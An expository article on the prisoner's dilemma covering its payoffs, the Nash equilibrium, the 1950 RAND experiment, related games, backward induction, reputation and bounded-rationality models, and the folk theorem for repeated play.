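# The prisoner's dilemma among sophisticated agents: when defection is predicted and when cooperation can be sustained

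## The prisoner's dilemma and the terms needed to analyse it

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Scholars in economics, politics, biology and philosophy have used the game to model problems ranging from arms races to the provision of public goods.

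The name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker told in 1950. The police hold two accomplices in separate cells and have only enough evidence for a minor charge. A prosecutor offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a medium sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve a short one. Staying silent is cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing is defecting. Whatever the accomplice does, a prisoner shortens his own sentence by confessing. If each cares only about his own sentence, both confess, and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent.

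### The payoff table and its two conditions

A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. In each cell of the table below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses these same numbers for two firms that can each bid high (cooperate) or low (defect). If both bid high, each earns 3, the reward (R). If both bid low, each earns 1, the punishment (P). If one bids low and the other bids high, the low bidder earns 5, the temptation (T), and the high bidder earns 0, the sucker's payoff (S).

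The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Because T exceeds R, defecting is the better reply to a cooperator; otherwise neither player would want to leave mutual cooperation. Because P exceeds S, defecting is also the better reply to a defector; otherwise a player who was sure the other would defect would rather cooperate. Because R exceeds P, both players do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Only the ranking matters for this condition, so payoffs of 100, 3, 2 and 0 would also satisfy it.

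For repeated play, authors usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two players who alternate in this way average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. If T were 7, they would average 3.5 by alternating, more than by steady cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) notes that players can sometimes do better than mutual cooperation even in a single game. With T at 7, two players who each cooperate with probability 5/6, independently of each other, expect about 3.08 apiece, compared with 3 if both are certain to cooperate.

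### Dominance, equilibrium and Pareto improvement

An action is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. Defection is dominant here, since it yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for this argument, each player needs to know only their own payoffs and need not predict what the other will do.

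Such a view becomes necessary if, for example, Column's temptation payoff drops from 5 to 2 while Row's payoffs stay the same. Column would now rather cooperate with a cooperator (3 over 2) but still prefers to defect against a defector (1 over 0), so Column has no dominant action. Column must reason that Row, being rational, will defect, and therefore defects too. Both players still defect, but this outcome now depends on what Column knows about Row.

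A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash introduced the idea in a one-page article in 1950, and Holt and Roth (2004) treat it as the centrepiece of modern game theory in *The Nash equilibrium*. The only equilibrium among the four cells is mutual defection. If both players cooperate, either gains 2 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player gains 1 by defecting too. If both defect, a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0.

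A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is one, because it raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. Any change from the other three outcomes would make at least one player worse off. Mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium, is therefore also the only outcome that allows a Pareto improvement. This interested the first people to study the game, who doubted that real players would settle for mutual defection.

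### The experiment of 1950 and the terms for repeated play

In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on military strategy, had two colleagues play one hundred rounds of the game against each other. The players were the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) gives the payoffs, which were in pennies and favoured the column player. Mutual cooperation paid half a cent to Row and one cent to Column, and mutual defection paid nothing to Row and half a cent to Column. A lone defector earned one cent as Row or two as Column, and a lone cooperator lost one cent in either role. Both payoff conditions hold for each player.

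Row took home 40 cents and Column 65 cents. Row would have earned nothing and Column 50 cents if both had always defected, compared with 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow of the Future*, reports that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, which includes extracts from the players' notes, Row kept defecting out of annoyance at Column's larger share, and Column retaliated on the next move. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, then Row defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

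Flood and Dresher took the results as evidence that people do not tend to play Nash equilibria. Nash, who commented on their draft, objected that the session was one long game rather than a hundred short ones, because each player could react to what the other had done. A strategy for the long game is a full plan that covers every such reaction. Nash wrote that always defecting was still the only exact equilibrium, but that two players come very near to equilibrium over a hundred rounds if each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. This strategy, now called grim trigger, gives an exact equilibrium if the stopping point is uncertain or if payoffs carry interest. Nash also remarked on how inefficiently the two men had played. Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their own interpretation.

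A single pair of players, with unequal shares and only pennies at stake, could hardly settle the question. But the last rounds fit Nash's reading better, because players who treated each round as a separate game would have had no reason to cooperate sixteen times in a row and then stop just before the end.

Tucker wrote his story a few months later, for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005), who has collected the documents, dates the handout, titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. The name "prisoner's dilemma" seems not to have appeared in print until 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

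Skyrms observes that Nash's comments already contain much of the vocabulary for repeated games. The stage game is the game that the players repeat. The discount factor δ is the weight of the next round relative to this one. It can represent impatience or the probability that there is a next round. If it represents the probability, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is ten when δ = 0.9. Mutual cooperation in every round is then worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each player, and mutual defection is worth 10.

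In games that unfold over time, a Nash equilibrium can include threats that nobody would want to carry out, so long as nobody ever has to. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose threats and promises would also be worth carrying out after every possible history. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. At δ = 0.9, two players who both use it are in Nash equilibrium. If one of them defects once by accident and both go on copying, the player who retaliates receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26.3. If that player ignored the defection instead, both would return to cooperation and receive 3 each per round, worth 30. Retaliation is therefore not worth carrying out, so the pair is not subgame-perfect.

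Grim trigger meets the stricter standard at this δ, provided that a defection by either player triggers permanent defection by both. After that, a player who goes back to cooperating gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later. Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium depends heavily on whether the players know which round is last. If they do, they can reason backwards from that round to defection in every round (backward induction). Without a known last round, and if δ is high enough, cooperation is among the many equilibria that the folk theorem describes.

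### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

All of this assumes that the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Parable of the Prisoners* (Guerra-Pujol, 2013) counts it as one of 78 possible two-person games, and changing a single number in the table can turn it into a neighbouring game. The orderings below follow *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025), and the last column omits equilibria in which players randomise.

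| Game | T | R | P | S | Ordering | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T > R > P > S | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | R > T > P > S | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0 | T > R > S > P | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Deadlock | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | T > P > R > S | Both defect |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Cooperating is best if the other cooperates, and the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) sets the payoffs at 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector, and varies T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, from 1 to 5. A player who thinks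 the other equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 1.5 from cooperating and, when T is 2, also 1.5 from defecting. When T is between 2 and 3, defecting has the higher expected payoff, and game theorists call mutual defection risk-dominant. When T exceeds 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, as when two drivers head for each other and neither swerves. Each player wants to yield if the other will hold firm, and to hold firm otherwise. Predicting mutual defection would therefore be a mistake, because the open question is which player will yield. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) mentions the game's best-known application, nuclear brinkmanship. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) attributes the problem in chicken to greed and the problem in the stag hunt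 to fear. Both are present in a prisoner's dilemma, since a player gains by defecting on a cooperator and loses by cooperating with a defector.

Defection is dominant in deadlock too, but both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so there is no loss to repair.

An observer who sees two parties defect cannot tell from that alone whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock, but what would help them cooperate depends on which it is. In a stag hunt, convincing each party that the other will cooperate is enough. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, that assurance does not help, because a player certain of the other's cooperation still earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. In a deadlock, neither party wants help cooperating. Some critics, including the economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, argue that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model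 for cooperation that is difficult but possible, because cooperation is not an equilibrium in a true prisoner's dilemma. On that view, the stag hunt may be the better model.

The payoffs used to classify a game must also reflect everything the players expect to follow from their actions. A letter to the journal Inference describes a hypothetical prisoner who betrays his partner, goes free and is shot by the partner's cousin a week later. If the prisoners expect a milder revenge that lowers the value of betraying a silent partner by 3 points, T falls from 5 to 2 and the game becomes the stag hunt in the table.

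### Sophistication and selfishness

A sophisticated player foresees the consequences of each action, works out how the other player will reason, and knows that the other is doing the same. Game theorists usually make a stronger assumption, called common knowledge of rationality, under which everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This assumption doesn't change the prediction in a single prisoner's dilemma, because dominance already settles what a player should do. It matters in the altered game where Column had to work out Row's choice, and in repeated play, where the value of an action depends on how the other player will respond to it. In a stag hunt, two players with common knowledge of rationality can still end up in either equilibrium, and each may face strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about which equilibrium the other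 expects.

The players need not be selfish, because payoffs stand for whatever they care about, which may include each other. Suppose that the table shows money, and that each player values a unit for the other at some fraction w of a unit for themselves. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3w, mutual defection 1 + w, defecting on a cooperator 5, and cooperating with a defector 5w. While w is below 1/4, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1/4 and 2/3, it becomes chicken, because a player now prefers to cooperate with a defector than to defect as well. Above 2/3, cooperation is dominant. People who cooperate when the monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be reasoning correctly, because what they value may make it a different game.

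Concern for others does not always remove the dilemma, however. Two charities that compete for the same donors may both be unselfish, but if each values only its own cause, they can rank the four outcomes as the prisoners do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states more generally that when members of a group rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, each may achieve less than if they had not pursued those goals rationally.

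## Theory: single games and games with a known last round

Written out in full, the dominance argument for two players who meet once, choose without seeing each other's choice and never meet again has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The other player will either cooperate or defect.
2. The two choices are independent, so the chance that the other cooperates is the same whichever action a player takes.
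3. If the other cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3.
4. If the other defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0.
5. A rational player takes the action with the higher expected payoff.
6. So a rational player defects.

Defecting has the higher expected payoff whatever a player believes about the other. If the other player cooperates with probability p, defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) and cooperating is worth 3p. The difference is 1 + p, so defecting is better by 1 to 2 points.

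The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows that other ways of solving a game require players to know more. For example, the known conditions that guarantee a Nash equilibrium require each player to already know what the other will choose. Defection in a single prisoner's dilemma doesn't require this knowledge. Cleverer players will also defect as long as their choices are independent, which may not hold if they are near-copies of each other or can read each other's intentions.

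The argument also requires that the players have only these two actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which either player can decline to play, which gives both players a payoff between 1 and 3. If that payoff is 2, declining is a better reply to a defector than defecting is, so defection is no longer dominant and mutual defection is not an equilibrium.

### Working back from the last round

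When one player moves first, that player has to predict how the other will respond. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer with the later corn would have to help first, and expects no help in return once the neighbour's harvest is in. He therefore doesn't help, the neighbour doesn't help him either, and both lose their harvests. The second mover does better by defecting whatever the first has done, so the first mover can expect 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The first mover defects because of this prediction and not because defection is dominant, since cooperating would be better with a neighbour certain to copy the move.

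Backward induction applies the same reasoning to longer games. Suppose two players play ten rounds, choose simultaneously in each, and see the result before the next begins. Always defecting is not dominant in this longer game. Against grim trigger it earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, whereas cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. The case for defection has to start from the end:

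- In round 10 there is no future to protect, so both players defect, whatever has happened before.
- In round 9 both know that they will defect in round 10 regardless. Nobody can reward or punish what they do now, so both defect.
- In round 8 both know this about rounds 9 and 10, so both defect, and the same step takes them back to round 1.

Each player ends with 10 points, when steady cooperation would have given each 30.

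Defection after every possible history is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In any Nash equilibrium, too, both players defect in every round. Suppose that two strategies were in Nash equilibrium and led somebody to cooperate, and consider the last round in which this happens. The player who cooperates there could gain at least 1 point by defecting instead. This would lose the player nothing later, because both were going to defect in the remaining rounds for 1 point each, and a player can always secure at least 1 point a round by defecting. The player would therefore do better by switching, so the two strategies were not in equilibrium. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the result also holds for correlated equilibria, in which the players can act on signals from a common source.

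### What the ten-round argument assumes

Backward induction requires the players to have common knowledge of an upper limit on the number of rounds, but not of the exact number. The philosopher Gregory Kavka seems to have been the first to observe this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who cannot make more than one sale a second or live a thousand years. The shopkeeper and a customer can therefore be sure that they will do business fewer than 10¹² times, and by backward induction neither should ever deal fairly with the other. This requires them to reason back from a transaction they know they will never reach, each confident that the other is doing the same. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation In Repeated Games*, proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium.

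The players must also know enough about each other's rationality. In round 10, each player only needs to be rational. In round 9, each must also know that the other is rational, in order to expect defection in round 10. In round 8, each must also know that the other knows this, and so on back to round 1, which requires nine levels of knowledge. Common knowledge of rationality provides all of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that in a long chain of reasoning like this, even small uncertainties can put the conclusion in doubt.

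Finally, the players must keep these beliefs even after seeing moves that the argument rules out. If both have cooperated for eight rounds, each must still expect in round 9 that the other will defect in round 10, although the other has never defected.

### The dispute over surprising moves

Pettit and Sugden (1989) challenged this last assumption in *The Backward Induction Paradox*. As *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) summarises their objection, the players have no justification for believing that they will be rational in later rounds. A player could exploit this by opening "irrationally" if a rational opponent would respond by cooperating for most of the game. The assumptions would then imply both that a rational player always defects and that the same player would gain by not doing so.

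In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann defended backward induction by proving that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is not such a game, because its players move simultaneously within each round. Much of the debate has therefore concerned the centipede game, a related game that raises the same problem more starkly.

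In one version, five one-dollar bills lie on a table and two players take turns removing one or two. The game ends when somebody takes two or the bills run out, and both players keep what they have taken. If each takes one bill at every turn, the first player finishes with three dollars and the second with two. By backward induction, the first player takes two bills immediately, which ends the game with three still on the table. If the first player takes only one, the second has seen a move that the theory rules out and has to predict what the first player will do next.

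Critics of Aumann's theorem concentrated on its assumption that players would act rationally even at points in the game that they know they will never reach. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that this assumption isn't needed in the centipede game. It is enough for the players to have common knowledge at the start that everyone will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Suppose that the third move is the last one they could reach. The first player would take two bills there, finishing with 3 dollars and leaving the second player with 1. Knowing this, the second player would rather take two bills at the second move and leave with 2 dollars, so they can't reach the third move after all. The same reasoning rules out the second move, so the game must end at the first.

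In *Rationality and backward induction*, Ken Binmore (1997) used the centipede to criticise formal arguments on both sides of the debate. Binmore argues that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of a judgement about what would happen after leaving it. Leaving it would be evidence of irrationality, which the other player would be foolish to ignore. Aumann insists that his theorem does not cover what players would do off the path. Binmore concludes that the theorem therefore can't explain why staying on the path is rational. In the five-bill game, a first player who takes one bill ends up with 3 dollars if the second player also takes one, and with 1 dollar otherwise. Taking two bills guarantees 2 dollars. The first player should therefore take one bill if they think the second is more likely than not to do the same.

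The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Aumann defines knowledge as absolute certainty, which no observation can overturn, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pettit and Sugden's argument concerns common belief, which players can revise. Halpern's *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (2016) compares Aumann's theorem with an apparently contrary result by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. It attributes the difference to how each interprets the claim that a player would be rational if they reached a given point, and gives a model in which both results are true. Binmore himself accepts in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim can be justified if knowledge is suitably reinterpreted.

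Backward induction can also work with less than common knowledge of rationality. *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (Winter, 1994) identifies a minimal condition for games of perfect information: each player must know that the players will be rational at later decision points, whatever they did at earlier ones. This condition can still hold after a surprising move, but Pettit and Sugden consider it unjustified to expect rational play from someone who has just played irrationally. Aumann's theorem is valid for players who are certain of each other's rationality, but it gives little guidance about players who are only very confident of it, since they can change their minds.

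### How a little doubt restores cooperation

To see how much doubt is needed, suppose that the other player uses grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. In a ten-round game, a player who knows this can defect in every round, or can cooperate for as long as the other player does but defect in the last round. The table shows what each plan earns.

| | Against grim trigger | Against constant defection |
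|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until the last round** | 32 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Opening with cooperation risks 1 point for a possible gain of 18, because the player finds out in round 1 which kind of opponent this is. It is at least as good as always defecting when 18q ≥ 1 − q, that is, when q is at least 1/19. For n rounds the possible gain is 2(n − 1), and the threshold is

q ≥ 1/(1 + 2(n − 1)).

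The longer the game, the more certain a player must be that the other won't reciprocate before it makes sense to defect from the start. The probability of reciprocation must be below 1/3 for two rounds, 1/19 for ten and 1/199 for a hundred.

In this example the opponent's strategy is fixed from the beginning. In the model that made the idea famous, a rational opponent can also choose to imitate a player with a fixed strategy. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, assume that Column sees a small probability q that Row can only play tit for tat. Otherwise Row is an ordinary rational player. If a rational Row ever departs from tit for tat, both players know from then on that Row is rational, and they defect for the rest of the game.

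Row therefore has a reputation to protect. If q = 1/10 and a hundred rounds remain, constant mutual defection gives each player 100 points. Column can instead cooperate until Row first defects, and defect from then on. This earns 3 points a round if Row is the tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 of the 100 points if Row is rational, so Column can expect at least 119. A player who uses tit for tat never finishes more than 5 points behind the other, so a rational Row who imitates it can count on nearly as much as Column. If Row defects now on a cooperating Column, Row gets 5 points and then 1 in each of the 99 remaining rounds, or 104 in all. Continuing to imitate tit for tat is worth more than 111, even on the most pessimistic assumptions in the proof.

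With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Kreps and colleagues' formula implies that a rational Row always imitates tit for tat while more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. At q = 1/10, that threshold is 62 rounds, regardless of the game's length. Until then, Column learns nothing from Row's cooperation, because both kinds of Row behave alike. The maximum number of rounds in which anyone defects depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so defection can take up only a small share of a long game.

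The formula does not guarantee any cooperation in a ten-round game at this q, partly because the bounds are loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, Column is certain of facing tit for tat, so defection should occur only in the last round, but the formula allows it in the last ten.

The doubt can even be about another player's beliefs. Suppose that Row is rational and Column knows it, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then plays tit for tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because doing so gives Column a higher payoff. Kreps and colleagues show that further layers of such doubt can be added. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it isn't common knowledge that Row is not a tit-for-tat player.

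Other kinds of doubt sustain cooperation less reliably. Column might suspect that Row prefers mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator (R exceeds T), as in a stag hunt. If each player has a small suspicion of this kind about the other, cooperation until the last few rounds is an equilibrium. But so is defection throughout, and the players cooperate only if each expects the other to. If only one of them is under suspicion, cooperation disappears completely. The player with known, ordinary payoffs will certainly defect in the last round, and even a player who prefers mutual cooperation would rather defect against a defector. Both therefore defect in the last round, and cooperation unravels from there as before.

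According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a more general result: suitable doubts can support any level of cooperation. This makes the theory less useful for prediction, because an economist who can choose what the players are unsure about can explain almost any result. The tit-for-tat version makes a more specific prediction. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Andreoni and Miller, reports that this version performed well in a laboratory test.

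### Nearly best results and limited memory

Players who have no doubts about each other can also sustain cooperation if they are willing to forgo small gains. The economist Roy Radner analysed such players using epsilon equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing only their own strategy. If two players use grim trigger throughout a fixed-length game, the most either can gain by deviating is 2 points, by defecting in the last round. A player who defects one round earlier gains 2 points in that round but loses them in the next, and one who defects before that loses points overall. The 2-point gain averages 0.2 a round over ten rounds and 0.02 over a hundred. Players who consider an average of 0.02 too small to matter can therefore cooperate throughout a hundred-round game. This is what Nash meant when he told Flood and Dresher that grim trigger came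 very near to equilibrium in their experiment.

How convincing this is depends on when the players do the calculation. Before the game starts, an extra 2 points on a total of 300 looks negligible. In the last round, defecting raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5, so a player who reconsiders then has good reason to defect.

In a 1985 paper on bounded complexity, Abraham Neyman instead considered players with limited memory. Theorists often represent such a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the other player's action determines which state comes next. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth needs ten states, because the other player's steady cooperation doesn't indicate which round it is, so the machine has to count.

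Suppose two players in a ten-round game can each choose any machine with two to nine states. If both choose grim trigger, neither can do better by switching, because the only improvement would be to defect in the last round alone, and no available machine can do that. Mutual cooperation in all ten rounds is therefore an exact equilibrium. With a tenth state, a player could count to the end, and grim trigger would no longer be a best reply to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later work by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, who found that many highly cooperative strategies are equilibria among players with limited computing power. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, both for these machines and for Radner's players.

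### More capable players

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it may seem unfortunate that these theories attribute cooperation to some deficiency in knowledge or ability. Among Radner's and Neyman's players, greater ability does threaten cooperation. A player who can count to the last round and wants the extra 2 points will defect in that round. An opponent who foresees this will defect a round earlier, and the same reasoning, which limited players never begin, can extend defection back to round 1.

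Reputation is different because it depends on doubt, not on weak reasoning. A rational Row imitates tit for tat because Row can see that a single defection would end cooperation for good. A short-sighted Row would take the 5 points and lose far more over the following rounds. Greater foresight therefore makes a reputation more worth building, provided that the other player is still unsure what type of player Row is. Capable players may also be better at working out each other's type, which could remove the doubt. But in the grim-trigger example with a hundred rounds, a player should defect from the start only if more than about 99.5 per cent certain that the other always defects.

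## Theory: games with no known last round

Backward induction starts from a round that both players know to be the last. If there is instead the same chance, δ, of another round after every round, the players have as much of a future to protect in round 10 as in round 1. There is no round in which both must defect because no future remains, so backward induction can't start. The game doesn't have to last forever. At δ = 0.9, the chance of going beyond 100 rounds is about 1 in 38,000, but unlike the shopkeeper and the customer, the players have no maximum number of rounds to reason back from.

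Axelrod (2000) calls the influence of these later rounds the shadow of the future, and argues that it gives even egoists a basis for cooperation. How long the shadow must be depends on what a defector stands to lose. If both players use grim trigger, a player who defects gains T − R, or 2 points, in the current round. From then on both defect, and the player loses R − P, also 2 points, in every round that follows. Those losses are worth 2(δ + δ² + …) = 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Defecting doesn't pay if they are at least as large as the gain:

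(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4 = 1/2, or an expected length of two rounds. At δ = 0.4, a defector expects 5.67 points in all and a cooperator 5. At δ = 0.9, the defector expects 14 and the cooperator 30.

No other strategy can sustain mutual cooperation in every round at a lower δ, because a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting, and grim trigger already limits a defector to that. The players could still take turns defecting, one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, the arrangement is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/4. The player who gets 0 in this round accepts it in order to get 5 in the next.

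The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 2/3, because the punishment for defecting would be milder. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, it would fall to 1/4. The threshold is higher when the other player takes time to notice a defection, since the defector collects the temptation payoff for longer.

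### Tit for tat against itself

Tit for tat punishes defection more mildly than grim trigger because a defector can end the punishment by cooperating once. Players must therefore be more patient for tit for tat to sustain cooperation.

A player facing tit for tat is always in one of two situations, because the opponent is about to either cooperate or defect, depending only on the player's own last action. At least one best plan therefore takes the same action whenever the same situation recurs. This leaves three plans to compare: cooperating throughout, defecting throughout, and alternating between defecting and cooperating.

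Defecting throughout earns 5 and then 1 in every later round, exactly as it does against grim trigger, so cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. Alternating earns an extra 2 points in the first round. In the second the player cooperates while the other retaliates, and gets 0 where steady cooperation would have paid 3. After that the cycle starts again. Cooperating is at least as good as alternating when

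δ(R − S) ≥ T − R, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 here. Tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium against itself only if both conditions hold, so the threshold is 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points and defecting throughout 6.5, but alternating is worth 7.8.

Patience also makes a player less willing to punish a defection that has already happened. In the earlier example at δ = 0.9, overlooking an accidental defection yielded more than starting an endless alternation of retaliation. The same holds whenever 3/(1 − δ) exceeds 5/(1 − δ²), which simplifies to δ > 2/3. This is also the threshold for deterring the first defection, so at every δ above it, the wronged player would rather not carry out the punishment.

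At δ = 2/3 the wronged player is indifferent between retaliating and cooperating, but tit for tat still fails after a round in which both players defect. It then has them defect for ever, earning 1 point each per round. A player who cooperated instead would earn 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which averages 2 points a round at this δ. With these payoffs, tit for tat is therefore never subgame-perfect against itself. With other payoffs it can be, but only if T − R equals P − S, and then only at a single value of δ.

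### The folk theorem

Repeated play can sustain many outcomes besides steady cooperation. The folk theorem describes their range, and is so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Authors have since stated it differently, and Rasmusen (1992) attributes the differences to how they define "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" and how they calculate payoffs in an endless game.

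In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the four outcomes produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets more than 1, the lowest payoff the other can force on them. The precise version of the theorem is that, for every pair meeting both conditions, there is a level of δ below 1 such that, at any higher δ, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players those averages.

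The proof for this game goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. The players follow whatever pattern produces the average payoffs, and if anyone deviates, they switch permanently to the equilibrium of the stage game, which here is mutual defection. Friedman explicitly considered only Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that the strategies are also subgame-perfect. Fudenberg and Maskin also assume that players can act on a public random signal, such as a coin toss that both see. Without one, the players may only be able to approximate some of the average payoffs.

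Fudenberg and Maskin's own contribution matters more in other games, where players can force each other's payoffs below those of the stage game's equilibrium. In their two-player proof, after a deviation, each player spends a fixed number of rounds playing the strategy that most limits what the other can earn, and then both return to the original pattern. If anyone deviates during the punishment, it starts again. With three or more players, punishing one may lower the others' payoffs, so the equilibrium rewards the punishers afterwards. The theorem fails in one of their examples because all three players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender.

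Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the range of equilibria is very wide. If both players are patient enough, Row could defect in three rounds out of every five while Column always cooperates, for averages of 4.2 for Row and 1.2 for Column. Column accepts this because the alternative is an average of 1. An equilibrium can also start with a long run of defection by one player. In one example with δ = 0.95, Row defects and Column cooperates for ten rounds, both cooperate from then on, and any departure from this plan leads to permanent defection. Column expects about 36 points from following the plan and 20 from defecting at once. Any other sequence of ten opening rounds could also be part of an equilibrium at this δ, so an observer who saw only those rounds could never conclude that the players were out of equilibrium.

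Permanent defection is also an equilibrium for every value of δ. Modica (2025) gives a short proof that works for any repeated game. If the other player's future actions don't depend on what a player does today, the player should choose the best reply for today, which against a constant defector is to defect. The folk theorem therefore shows that patient players can sustain cooperation, but not that they will. Greater patience doesn't narrow the prediction either, because it makes more patterns of play sustainable without ruling out permanent defection.

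### Which equilibrium to expect

Two players at δ = 0.9 may both know that cooperation is an equilibrium and still not know whether the other will try it. A common way to measure this strategic uncertainty is to reduce the repeated game to a choice between grim trigger and always defecting. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) sets out and tests this approach. The table shows what each strategy earns at δ = 0.9.

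| | Against grim trigger | Against always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

These four payoffs form a stag hunt. Compared with always defecting, grim trigger loses a player 1 point if the other always defects and gains 16 if the other also uses grim trigger. If p is the probability that the other player uses grim trigger, the two strategies have equal expected payoffs when 16p = 1 − p. The critical belief p* is therefore 1/17, and a player who thinks the other is more likely than that to use grim trigger should use it too. This threshold is close to the 1/19 for a game of exactly ten rounds, and ten rounds is also the expected length at this δ.

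In general, trying to cooperate costs P − S against a constant defector, because the player receives S in the first round and P afterwards. The gain against grim trigger is

G = [R − (1 − δ)T − δP]/(1 − δ),

and the critical belief is p* = (P − S)/(P − S + G). With the usual payoffs this comes to (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). At δ = 0.5 it equals 1, so a player must be certain of the other's cooperation. It falls to 0.5 at δ = 0.6 and to 0.2 at δ = 0.75.

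When p* is below 1/2, a player who thinks the two strategies equally likely does better with grim trigger, which is then the less risky, or risk-dominant, choice. The boundary lies where the cost equals the gain:

δ = (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

Here that threshold is 0.6. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium but a risky one. At δ = 0.55, a player should try cooperating only if they are at least 69 per cent confident that the other player will too.

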